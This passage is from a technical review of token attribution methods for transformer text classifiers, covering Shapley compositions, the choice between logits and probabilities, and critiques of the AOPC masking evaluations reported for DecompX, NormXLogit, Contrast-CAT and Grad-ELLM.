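The uniform distribution acts as zero here, since combining it with any other distribution leaves that distribution unchanged. Each token receives a distribution, called its Shapley composition, and combining all of these with a base distribution gives the model's prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only attribution rule that satisfies the usual conditions for Shapley values (linearity, symmetry and completeness) under this way of combining distributions.

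In a softmax classifier, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. One can therefore get the same result from ordinary Shapley values, as long as both calculations average over missing tokens in terms of logits. Compute the values for every logit and apply softmax to each token's row. The softmax discards the common shift. For the toy classifier, with missing tokens as zero vectors and therefore a uniform base:

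| Token | Shapley values of the logits | Shapley composition |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2, 0, −2 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| B | 0, +2, 0 | 11%, 79%, 11% |
| C | −1, 0, +1 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| **Combined** | **1, 2, −1** | **26%, 71%, 4%** |

(Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.) All three heads from the start of this section give the same compositions.

Noé and colleagues suggest showing the compositions as bar charts, but these are easy to misread. Their geometry uses the ratio of each bar to the geometric mean of the three. A's bar for class 2 is 12% and the mean is also 12%, so A is neutral towards class 2. It raises class 2 relative to class 3 by the same factor as it lowers class 2 relative to class 1. On the chart, though, the bar looks like evidence against class 2 because it is well below 33%, the height of each bar in an even split.

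The length of a composition in this geometry measures a token's overall influence on the prediction, whatever its direction. It is calculated by subtracting the average over the classes from each of the token's logit contributions, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. This gives 2.83 for A, 1.63 for B and 1.41 for C. This general importance score takes the output head into account.

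The evidence so far consists of small demonstrations, which Noé and colleagues present as proofs of concept. They explained support vector machines, which are much simpler than transformers, on flower measurements and on handwritten digits reduced to a few features. Like ordinary Shapley values, compositions require a lot of computation when there are many inputs. The estimation method also assumes that the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

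### The case for raw logits

Despite the shift argument, raw logits are a common choice, and they are the default in the library described by Poché and colleagues, which also offers probabilities and log probabilities. According to Wang and Wang, people often explain logits without having chosen to. Classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the final softmax, so tools such as Captum explain the logit even with methods meant for probabilities.

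*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) recommends logits or well-calibrated class scores because attributions of probabilities change with the set of labels. Deleting class 3 from the toy classifier changes A's effect on the log odds of class 2 from −1.52 to −2, although nothing about A or class 2 has changed. A's attribution for the class 2 logit stays at 0. Logits also don't saturate, and a decomposition such as DecompX can divide them among the tokens without approximating the softmax.

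If the aim is to trace how a network computes its scores, raw-logit explanations should differ between the three heads at the start of this section, because the heads are different networks. But most readers of a heatmap want to know why the model preferred one label, and raw-logit attributions don't give a definite answer to that. Wang and Wang also recommend choosing by purpose. In their images, logit-based maps were better at locating the object, while probability-based maps were better at showing what distinguished it from similar ones.

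The objection does not apply if each class has its own sigmoid, as in models that can assign several labels to a text. Raising all the logits then raises all the probabilities, so each logit is meaningful on its own.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a variant of integrated gradients for images. The method's evaluation score was worse with logits than with probabilities in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers. Softmax saturation may hurt the method less than expected because the path from the baseline passes through inputs where the softmax is not yet saturated. The method can therefore pick up changes in probability that the gradient at the original input would miss.

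For a softmax text classifier, a user can keep the advantages of logits and still remove the common shift. With any linear attribution method, the user only needs to compute the logit attributions for all classes, then subtract the foil's column or, if there is no obvious foil, the average of all the columns.

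## What the experiments measure and find

Few experiments on these methods test differences between classes. Most hide the tokens that a method ranks highest for the predicted class and measure how far that class's probability falls.

### Scoring a ranking by masking tokens

AOPC is the average fall in the predicted class's probability. For $M$ texts, with $K$ per cent of the tokens masked,

$$\text{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(K)})\Big]$$

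Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class of text $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(K)}$ is the same text with its top-ranked tokens masked. Papers usually average the result over several values of $K$.

"Slow but superb." has four maskable tokens, because CLS and the separator must stay. Suppose masking a token subtracts exactly its scores in the invented table from the logits. Masking "superb", the top token for "positive", then changes the logits from −1.0 and 2.0 to 0.8 and −0.4. The probability of "positive" falls from 95% to 23%, so this text contributes 0.72 to AOPC at $K$ = 25.

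The same deletion gives two other common measures. Accuracy after masking is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly. Here the prediction flips to "negative", which counts as an error if the review's label is "positive". *Contrast-CAT* uses the name log-odds for the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, here log(0.23/0.95) = −1.41. The log odds in the previous section instead compare a class with all the others. The log-odds values printed in the paper are all positive, but this formula gives negative values when probabilities fall, so the paper's AOPC values are safer to use.

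All three measures depend only on how the scores rank the tokens, so doubling every score or putting zero in the wrong place would not change the result.

Modarressi and colleagues replace tokens with BERT's mask symbol instead of deleting them, because BERT was pre-trained on text with masked tokens. Llama 2 has no mask symbol, so Abbasi and colleagues delete the tokens. In both cases, the model classifies texts with most of their words missing.

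### DecompX on BERT

The table shows AOPC for BERT on the four datasets, averaged over the masked shares. The last three rows show versions of DecompX with one component left out.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
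| **DecompX** | **0.627** | **0.703** | **0.453** | **0.612** |
| Without the biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without the feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the output head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX leads on every dataset, by a wide margin on SST-2 and HateXplain. The accuracy figures show the same pattern. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy averages 40.8% after masking by DecompX and 57.7% after masking by ALTI. Because SST-2 has two classes of similar size, accuracy would be about 50% if masking only erased the evidence. An accuracy below 50% means that BERT tends to misclassify the masked texts, as one would expect if the words that oppose the prediction are still there.

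Modarressi and colleagues also masked the lowest-ranked tokens first, which should have little effect if the method ranks tokens well. On SST-2, the AOPC was −0.001 for DecompX, 0.040 for ALTI and 0.062 for integrated gradients. When only the top 10% of tokens remained, accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points with DecompX, 7.34 points with the best other vector-based method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

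In a third test, a new BERT was trained on only the top-ranked tokens, 20% of each text (40% for sentence pairs). With DecompX's selection it reached 92.2% on SST-2 and 66.3% on HateXplain, compared with 88.3% and 64.7% with ALTI's. This test favours a signed ranking for a reason unrelated to the quality of the scores. If BERT predicts "positive" for a mixed review, a signed ranking drops the negative words first, so the new classifier gets a one-sided text that is easy to label.

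### What removing the head changes

Leaving out the output head lowers AOPC by 54% on SST-2, 29% on HateXplain and 16% on each of the other two datasets. Modarressi and colleagues take this as evidence of the head's importance. On SST-2 and HateXplain, the drop is much larger than the one from leaving out the feed-forward networks, but on MNLI the two are nearly equal.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. Without the head, DecompX has only a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and Modarressi and colleagues rank the tokens by the lengths of these vectors. The ranking therefore loses both the class weights, which determine the directions that matter for each class, and the sign. A token that strongly opposes the predicted class can then rank near the top. Masking it raises that class's probability, whereas AOPC measures how much the probability falls.

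The invented table shows how much the sign alone can do. Rank the four tokens by their scores for "positive", first with the signs and then by absolute value:

| Share masked | Signed order | Fall in probability | Absolute order | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | superb | 0.72 | superb | 0.72 |
| 50% | + but | 0.80 | + slow | 0.33 |
| 75% | + full stop | 0.82 | + but | 0.45 |
| **Average** | | **0.78** | | **0.50** |

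Both rankings use the same scores from the same output head, and in this example the scores are assumed to be exactly right. Ranking by absolute score still lowers AOPC by more than a third, because it masks "slow" second, which removes the main evidence against "positive".

The missing control would keep the head and rank the tokens by the absolute value of their shares in the predicted class's logit. If this ranking scored close to 0.627 on SST-2, the class weights would explain most of the fall to 0.288; if it scored close to 0.288, the sign would. The test only requires re-sorting numbers that DecompX has already computed. One could also test the remaining combination, a sign without the head, by projecting each token's vector onto the whole CLS vector.

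The comparison with other methods has the same problem, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient baselines to Euclidean lengths, which removed the signs from gradient times input and integrated gradients. The table therefore compares one signed method with four unsigned ones. Their integrated gradients also used only about ten steps (a step size of 0.1), while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. A fair test would use signed sums for both gradient methods.

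Comparisons among the unsigned methods don't have this problem. DecompX without the head beats GlobEnc on three datasets, which supports carrying whole vectors through the layers. On SST-2, it does slightly worse than GlobEnc and much worse than ALTI.

AOPC is also a poor measure of general importance. A general score should treat "superb" and an equally influential opposing word alike, but AOPC penalizes it for ranking the opposing word high. A test of general importance would have to count changes in the model's output in either direction.

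### Other evidence about signs

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) provides some direct evidence on how to reduce a gradient to one number. It compares many configurations of four popular methods for text classifiers and concludes that configurations dismissed as suboptimal can outperform those claimed to be superior at uncovering words that a classifier uses as shortcuts. According to Modarressi and colleagues, none of three ways of reducing a gradient (the mean of its entries, the L1 length and the Euclidean length) was consistently best in those experiments. Only the mean can be negative, so keeping the sign evidently didn't always help. But finding a shortcut is a different task from lowering the probability of one class, and a word that dominates the decision may have a large gradient by any measure.

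*Contrast-CAT* reports a more striking comparison for one of its baselines, Att×Att-grads, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The table gives this baseline's AOPC on BERT when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first.

| | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att×Att-grads, highest first | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
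| Att×Att-grads, lowest first | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
| Contrast-CAT, highest first | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first is the same as reversing the sign of every score and deleting the highest-scoring tokens first, so the worst method in the comparison would have roughly matched the best if its signs had been reversed. A sign error in the calculation would explain this, such as using the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the class score rises. Scores that contain almost all the information needed for a high AOPC can still come last because of their sign. We can't infer from this result how the same scores would do as absolute values.

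### NormXLogit against gradients and DecompX

Abbasi and colleagues tested NormXLogit on BERT, DeBERTa (a later encoder) and Llama 2. They included a random ranking as a baseline. The table shows AOPC for two of the three models.

| | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | Llama 2, SST-2 | Llama 2, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.256 | 0.421 |
| Gradient times input | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.236 | 0.442 |
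| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.220 | 0.448 |
| Length of the word embedding | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.299 | 0.420 |
| LogAt | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.518 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | – | – |

On BERT, DecompX came first on all three classification tasks, though its lead on MNLI was small. On Llama 2, where Abbasi and colleagues did not run DecompX, LogAt and NormXLogit did best. The gradient methods did worse than random on SST-2. Results on DeBERTa were mostly similar, but integrated gradients narrowly beat NormXLogit on MNLI (0.571 against 0.566).

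Here too, Abbasi and colleagues used the L1 norm for the gradient methods, which discards sign, while DecompX, LogAt and NormXLogit kept their signs. This could explain part of the gap, and perhaps the gradient methods' failure on Llama 2. Without signs, a word with a large gradient ranks at the top even if it opposes the prediction.

The two papers also report different absolute values, although both use the smaller BERT. On MNLI, DecompX's AOPC is 0.703 in one and 0.585 in the other, and integrated gradients' is 0.579 and 0.466. Differences between methods are meaningful within a paper, but AOPC values can't be compared across the two papers.

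Accuracy after masking is inconsistent with AOPC for LogAt, although Abbasi and colleagues report that the two measures are consistent. On MNLI with BERT, LogAt's AOPC is 0.100 higher than integrated gradients', but its accuracy after masking, where lower is better, is 54.5%, compared with 48.6% for integrated gradients. The same reversal occurs on QNLI. NormXLogit does well on both measures, so multiplying by the length of the embedding seems to help more than AOPC alone would suggest.

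The fourth task, STS-B, has no classes. The model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, and the test measures how much masking lowers the correlation between its ratings and the correct ones.

| Correlation after masking (lower is better) | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.457 | 0.430 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.358 | 0.214 | 0.255 |
| Length of the word embedding | 0.321 | 0.199 | 0.251 |
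| LogAt | 0.313 | 0.423 | 0.167 |
| NormXLogit | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.233 |
| DecompX, vector lengths | 0.336 | – | – |

NormXLogit beats DecompX on BERT, but the comparison omits DecompX's last step. Abbasi and colleagues used vector lengths instead because the model has no classification head. However, the model has a regression head, and DecompX's method for splitting a score doesn't require more than one output. The result confirms that these vector lengths rank tokens poorly, since even the length of the word embedding does better.

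A regression task would suit the missing control because the correlation can fall whether masking raises or lowers a rating, so the test doesn't favour tokens that push the output in one direction. Comparing the absolute shares from the complete DecompX with the vector lengths would show what the head contributes when the sign matters less.

On this task, LogAt is the best method on Llama 2 but hardly better than random on DeBERTa. Its distance-based score for such tasks had little justification even before these experiments.

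### Contrast-CAT's lead

On BERT, Contrast-CAT has the highest AOPC on all four review datasets, averaging 0.696. TIS, which masks groups of tokens and measures the change in the output, averages 0.534. *Contrast-CAT* reports an average improvement of 1.30 times over the second-best method. The method also leads on AG News, a set of news articles (0.434 against 0.354 for TIS), and on four other models: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

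Much of this lead comes from the filter that selects its heatmaps, a deletion test much like the one that then scores them. Without the filter its average is 0.556, only 4% above TIS. The stricter the filter, the higher the score:

| Heatmaps kept | Average AOPC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.556 |
| Better than one standard deviation below the mean | 0.577 |
| Better than the mean | 0.639 |
| Better than one standard deviation above the mean | 0.696 |

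This filter doesn't need the correct labels, because anyone who has the classifier can run a deletion test on a new text. But the other methods had no such filter. Contrast-CAT still leads on BERT's four review datasets when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first, a test that the selection doesn't directly optimize. Its results on Llama 2 are mixed. On Amazon reviews, its AOPC in this test is 0.233, slightly worse than raw attention's 0.217 (lower is better).

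### Testing the other columns

AOPC and accuracy evaluate only one column of the per-class table, the one for the class the model predicts. When the model labels a HateXplain post "hate", both metrics use only the token ranking for "hate", so replacing the scores for "offensive" and "normal" with noise would not change either result.

Masking can also test the other columns. For each class, one would mask the tokens with the highest scores for that class and check that its probability falls, then mask the tokens with the most negative scores and check that it rises. In the worked example, masking "slow" raises the probability of "positive" from 95% to 99%. The rise is small because the probability saturates near 100%, even though the difference between the logits grows from 3.0 to 4.7. The log odds would therefore be a better measure than the probability, especially for classes the model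 considers very unlikely.

The lowest-first experiment of Modarressi and colleagues is a partial version of this test. With signed scores, it first masks the tokens that oppose the prediction, which should raise the prediction's probability. DecompX's result of −0.001 on SST-2 fits this, because rises for some texts or masked shares must have offset falls elsewhere. But the result is an average over many masked shares, so it can't separate the rises from the falls. Masking only the tokens with negative scores would be more informative, and would also test whether the method's zero point separates opposing tokens from supporting ones.

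Some experiments with language models do examine a second class. They use BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. In "The sister of doctors writes", the target is "writes" and the foil is "write". The word "sister" determines which is correct, so a good explanation should rank it high.

Abbasi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on five types of BLiMP sentence, using two measures. The dot product adds up the scores of the words that decide the grammar, and average precision depends on how those words rank. Suppose a method gives a sentence's four tokens the scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the first token is the deciding one. The dot product is then 0.3. The average precision is 0.5, because the deciding token ranks second.

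In almost every layer, NormXLogit identified the deciding words better than GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing. LogAt's scores for the foil matched the deciding words less well than its scores for the target, and the gap grew in the upper layers, which is evidence that the scores depend on the chosen output. But the scores for "plural", a word the model never had to predict, matched best, with a dot product of 0.28 and an average precision of 0.50 in layer 7, compared with 0.14 and 0.35 for the length of the word embedding alone. A method can therefore score high on this test without explaining the model's choice.

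Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on the difference between the target's logit and the foil's, so each token had one signed score for the comparison. They used nine types of BLiMP sentence, another set on subject-verb agreement, and sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". They ranked the words by score and measured the reciprocal of the rank of the highest-ranked word that decides the right answer. They left out the dot product because it favours methods whose scores are all positive.

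ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that ignores the mixing of tokens both did consistently better than gradient length, gradient times input and removal. The full version had an advantage when the deciding word was far from the prediction. In one example, the model must choose between "has" and "have". ALTI-Logit picks out the subject, "report", while the three other methods miss it and give different results from one another.

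These tests assume that the model follows the grammatical rule. If it uses some other cue to pick the right verb, a faithful explanation will score badly. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two types of sentence for this reason. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" show that the subject is plural, and the model could use either.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut comes closer to providing a known correct answer. The experimenter adds an artificial cue to the training texts so that it predicts the label, trains the classifier, and checks whether an attribution method ranks the cue at the top. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* turns this into a protocol with two measures. The motivation is that developers usually don't know in advance which shortcut a model has learned, and a good score on a standard test set won't reveal it.

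Unlike the others, this test doesn't rely on people's ideas of which words should matter, and it doesn't need to mask most of a text. But an unsigned score can pass if the test checks only the cue's rank. To test the per-class table, one could plant a different cue for each class and put two of them in the same text. Each cue should have a positive score for its own class and a negative score for the other, at least when the scores are differences between the two classes. Khakzar and colleagues used the same design in their images with two patches.

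### Decoder-only classifiers

Newer experiments use language models that classify by answering a prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) prompts Llama 3.1 and Mistral to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" and to answer questions about a passage with "true" or "false". It also includes two tasks in which the model writes free text.

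The attribution method Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's value vector by the gradient of the chosen output word's logit and by a weight based on attention. It then sets negative results to zero and adds up the results across layers. The scores are specific to the output word, which stands for a class, but they can't show that a token counts against that word.

The paper's larger contribution is a way to measure faithfulness. Two earlier measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, mask tokens at random according to their scores instead of masking a fixed share. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how little the output changes. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability and measures how much the output changes. The problem is that a method with higher scores overall keeps or removes more words. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated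 gradients kept 18, and the random scores got the better Soft-NS result (0.132 against 0.089).

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a fixed value $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words without changing how the words rank. They then vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

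Both measures use the distance between the model's two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary, which captures the size of a change but not its direction. Removing "slow" counts as a change even though it makes "positive" more likely. These measures therefore don't penalize an unsigned score for ranking opposing words high, as AOPC does, and they can't reward a correct sign.

On the corrected Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the best average for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Its lead over the runner-up was small, at 0.919 to 0.887 on one model and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes from a single dataset, the true-or-false questions, where the methods scored between about 1.6 and 2.4, while all scores on the other datasets were below 1. Without that dataset, raw attention and Value Zeroing would both be ahead of Grad-ELLM. On SST-2, random scores nearly matched Grad-ELLM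 on one model (0.312 against 0.315) and beat every method on the other. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM using the same measures they report.

No method was clearly best on the corrected Soft-NS. Huang and Chan found that the methods generally beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They left open whether the models need that many words for context or whether the methods order the top tokens badly.

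They also ran an ordinary deletion test, counting how often the answer changed. Averaged over the three classification tasks, raw attention from the last layer did better than all four gradient methods on both models. So a score that never uses the output layer can do well in practice, even on a test of the predicted class. This is consistent with the argument that such a score lacks a sign, because the sign makes little difference to the ranking if most influential words in a text support the answer.

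In the usual test, the model recomputes its attention weights after losing some words. Huang and Chan also ran a "fixed-routing" version, in which the model keeps the weights from the original text. DecompX treats attention weights as constants, so the fixed version would test its scores under conditions closer to that assumption, and the usual version would show how much it misses by ignoring changes in attention. Huang and Chan did not test DecompX, but among the methods they did test, several beat raw attention when the weights were fixed, and none was clearly best on Soft-NC.

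### Models and tasks tested

The table lists the models in the experiments that introduced each method, leaving aside translation.

| Method | Encoders | Decoder-only models |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | BERT, RoBERTa | – |
| NormXLogit | BERT, DeBERTa, RoBERTa | Llama 2 (7B) |
| Contrast-CAT | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | GPT-2, Llama 2 (7B) |
| ALTI-Logit | – | GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM (up to 1.5B) |
| Grad-ELLM | – | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral (7B) |

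DecompX is the only method in the table whose signed scores add up to each class's logit, and its tests cover only two encoders of modest size. Grad-ELLM has run on a much larger model, but it gives no negative scores. It also needs the model's gradients and attention weights, so outside researchers can't apply it to models available only through a company's interface.

The classification tasks also have few classes. Most have two, for which one signed number per token is enough, and MNLI and HateXplain have three. A full per-class table would be most useful for a task with many classes, such as sorting biographies into 27 professions, but the masking experiments on DecompX, NormXLogit and Contrast-CAT include no such task.
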